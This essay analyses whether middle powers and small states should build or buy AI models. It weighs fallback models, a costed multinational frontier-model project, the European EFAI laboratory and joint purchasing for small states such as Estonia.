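The Tony Blair Institute argues that governments should not train national models from scratch, because these soon become obsolete. It expects most of AI's value to come from adapting and using models, and wants governments to spend on data, shared software, tests and people who can adapt models. The best argument for this approach is that the investment keeps its value even if the state later gets access to a better model. A benefits office, for example, could use the same connected records and test cases with next year's model, whoever makes it. But good data and tools can't fully make up for a weaker model when an opponent has a stronger one.

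Many governments want their own models anyway. Goldman (2026), in *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers*, lists Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Israel and the UAE among the countries trying to build alternatives. *Against Comparative Advantage* defends such efforts with the example of the South Korean steelmaker POSCO. In 1969 the World Bank advised South Korea to concentrate on machinery, because the country had no iron ore and no natural advantage in steel. By 1981 the Bank was calling POSCO the world's most efficient steel producer. A country's strengths partly result from its investments, so a government that builds only on its current strengths may miss industries in which it could become strong.

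The comparison is imperfect because POSCO could sell much the same steel for years, while a model can be out of date within a year. But *Against Comparative Advantage* recommends domestic models as a fallback that is always available, with American models still the first choice, so its proposal does not require states to match the frontier. A fallback would also help in negotiations, because a customer with a decent alternative can refuse a bad price.

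Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, doubts that a fallback model some months behind the best American ones is worth much. He argues that a country is better off importing the American models as long as the United States keeps selling them. If those sales stop, he argues, the fallback won't protect anyone, and it will fall further behind because its developers can no longer study the leading models.

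This leaves out cut-offs that are short or partial, like the one in June. A ministry that lost its agents for 18 days would benefit from a model that was eight months old. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht himself recommends keeping such a developer available for emergencies. The value of a fallback depends on how long the emergency lasts, so a state should buy a modest one and not mistake it for a frontier programme.

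### What a joint frontier model would cost

If a permanent cut-off is the danger, a state needs a frontier model that no outsider controls. In June 2026, just after the order against Anthropic, Leicht worked out what this would take. He is a critic of the idea and says readers may take his essay either as a plan or as proof that the plan would never work.

He estimates that the project would cost $500 billion over four years. It would need about 3 million chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell series, and five to six gigawatts of power to run them.

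| Item | Cost, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Chips and secure data centres | 275–300 |
| Keeping voters and industry on side, for example with cheaper electricity | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying the useful parts of existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting and taking over computers until the new ones are ready | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign coding agents | 3 |
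| Total | 486–511 |

Leicht warns that his figures could be far off. Two of them look wrong, though correcting them wouldn't change the total much. He allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers on $5 million to $8 million a year, but they would cost at most $4.8 billion over four years. The $3 billion for electricity looks too low, since using 5.5 gigawatts constantly for one year would cost almost $5 billion at $100 per megawatt-hour.

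The price of chips matters far more. The European Union wants companies to build seven "gigafactories", large AI data centres with at least 100,000 chips each. It hopes to combine €10 billion of public money with €20 billion from investors (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). That is about $49,000 per chip, including the buildings, whereas Leicht budgets more than $90,000. His figure is higher partly because he adds a premium for security and inexperience, but €30 billion may also be too little for what the EU wants. Together, the seven sites would have less than a quarter of the chips he wants.

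Leicht thinks the likeliest members are the EU, Canada and Australia. Together they produce roughly $25 trillion a year, so their share would be

$500 billion / 4 years / $25 trillion = 0.5 per cent of GDP a year

If Britain, Japan and South Korea joined, the share would fall to about 0.36 per cent of GDP. In the smaller group, Germany would pay about $25 billion a year and Estonia about $225 million. Leicht told Reed that each six months of delay adds about $100 billion. At that rate, the total price has already reached $600 billion, which would take 0.6 per cent of the smaller group's GDP each year.

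Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle plan to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, according to Brookings. Leicht's figure for the project, $125 billion a year, is less than a fifth of that. He based it on what one leading American developer has scheduled. The gap with the five companies is less damaging than it looks, because they also need machines to serve billions of customers, while the project could spend its first years mostly on research.

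Other estimates are much lower. The United States Studies Centre opposes an Australian frontier model partly because training one is forecast to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Australia could afford that. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that a group of countries could build competitive models, and cites DeepSeek and Mistral as evidence that good design can reduce the cost. But a training estimate usually covers only the last step in making one model. Leicht's estimate also covers the failed experiments before it, the agents that help with the research and the models that follow. Counting those costs strengthens the Centre's case against an Australian model.

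### How the project could fail

The members have enough money but no agreed way to raise it. All EU member states must approve the bloc's long-term budget, and Brookings expects opponents to challenge any new joint borrowing in court. Once the project was funded, Leicht would expect a rudimentary model within months of the first data centres opening, and a frontier model perhaps two years after launch. During that time, an election in any participating country could lead its government to withdraw.

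Washington could also tempt members to leave, for example by offering one of them large data centres and exemption from export controls. If each member has a 10 per cent chance of leaving in any year, the chance that all three likely members stay for four years is 0.9¹², or 28 per cent. With six members it is 8 per cent. A larger group costs each member less but is more likely to lose one. If Australia left, the group would lose only about 7 per cent of its money, but the loss would be much greater if a third of the chips were there.

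Leicht's remedy is to make members commit most of their money, staff and data centres at the start, in a form they can't take back. They would own shares in the resulting company and lose them if they left early. This should deter a government that is merely losing interest from leaving, but one facing a serious security threat may leave anyway and give up the money.

Such threats could include restrictions on chips, stricter cloud contracts, tariffs on semiconductors and pressure through security ties, according to Brookings. Leicht adds that the United States could reduce the intelligence it shares with Europe, including on Ukraine. In August, Reuters reported a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led supply chain group that includes the EU, Japan and South Korea. The letter would tell signatories not to join "duplicative initiatives" that conflicted with Washington's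 expectations. Reuters could not establish whether officials would send it.

The project would need American chips, and American coding agents until it had built its own. Leicht proposes that members withhold ASML's machines and other supplies that American companies need if the United States blocks the chips. Nvidia, which wants many customers and depends on those supplies, would then have reason to lobby for the project.

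This might deter a complete ban, but officials in Washington could instead take six months longer to approve each export licence, which by Leicht's own rule might add $100 billion to the bill. Members would find it hard to start a trade war over such delays.

The project also has to attract people who already know how to build a frontier model. Leicht would hire them from American developers, partly for the methods they would bring. His budget includes $2.5 billion for seven founders and about $3.3 million a year for each of 3,000 technical staff. That is about 17 times the top salary Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised, and voters may object. The chance to gain this knowledge by hiring may also disappear, because developers increasingly keep their teams' work secret from one another.

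The Paris Peace Forum points out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But that count includes people who left those countries for California years ago. Leicht thinks some would return for a respected leader and a cause they believed in. The founders would have to be hired first, since good researchers will want to know whose judgement they are trusting.

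A simple calculation shows what a government has to believe before it pays. Let *C* be the total cost, *q* the chance of a lasting cut-off and *s* the chance that the project succeeds in time. As insurance, it is worth buying if the damage from a cut-off would be greater than

*C* / (*q* × *s*)

Four payments of 0.5 per cent make *C* equal to 2 per cent of one year's GDP. If the chance of a cut-off is 10 per cent and the chance of success is one in three, the damage would have to exceed 60 per cent of a year's GDP. If both chances are 50 per cent, it would have to exceed only 8 per cent. This ignores what the members could earn by selling the model. Still, the decision depends much more on how likely a lasting cut-off is than on whether the project costs $400 billion or $600 billion.

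### Europe's smaller laboratory

On 2 December 2026, seven European countries and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit laboratory. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) lists the founders as Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that private partners have promised €800 million over five years and that governments will add computing time. The total is just over €1 billion, and work should begin between April and June 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

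Leicht's project would spend that much in less than four days. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI, un laboratoire de recherche* (2026), an article written by AI agents, puts EFAI's computing time at 100 million chip-hours a year. That equals about 11,400 chips running constantly, compared with 3 million in Leicht's project.

EFAI will instead look for new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world, that might need less computing power. Leicht calls such searches long shots, because a rich American developer could look for the same ideas with more chips and copy any that worked. At this price, the search can still be a reasonable research investment, but governments should not postpone their access deals in the hope that EFAI will make them unnecessary.

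### Rich middle powers and small states

A rich middle power can combine several strategies. Japan buys American chips, cloud services and models, but also funds its own Japanese-language models. Chatham House calls this hedging and warns that it takes a lot of technical skill, because it means making products from different countries work together. Germany or Japan has the resources to do this and maintain a domestic fallback, and either could lead a joint frontier project if relations with Washington became much worse.

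Estonia can't do all of this and could never lead such a project, but it might join as a junior member. Leicht suggests that smaller countries could contribute money in return for guaranteed access but not a full vote. Estonia would then depend on Germany and France as well as on whoever supplied the chips, though as an EU member it would have more ways to complain to the German and French governments than to the US government.

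Smaller joint projects give a small state more influence. Luxembourg, with fewer than 700,000 people, is a founding member of EFAI. Switzerland built an open model called Apertus, which organisations in Austria, Norway, Singapore and Australia have helped run, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Singapore spent more than $50 million on a model for South-East Asian languages, which commercial models handled badly, and was willing to train models in data centres abroad. *On the Path to AI Sovereignty, AI Agency Offers a Shortcut* (Anthony, 2025) recommends this approach to poorer countries too. A state should spend its money on reducing the dependence that would hurt it most.

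Small states can also buy together. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* recommends this, along with shared standards and testing. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania could negotiate one contract for about 6 million people. If each had five specialists, the three countries could divide the tests among 15 people and share the results. Each country would still have to connect its own records.

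A joint frontier model would cost Estonia $225 million a year that it could otherwise spend at home. A tenth of that would pay for 45 evaluators and engineers at $500,000 each, if Estonia could find them. They would be useful whether its next model came from the United States, France or China.
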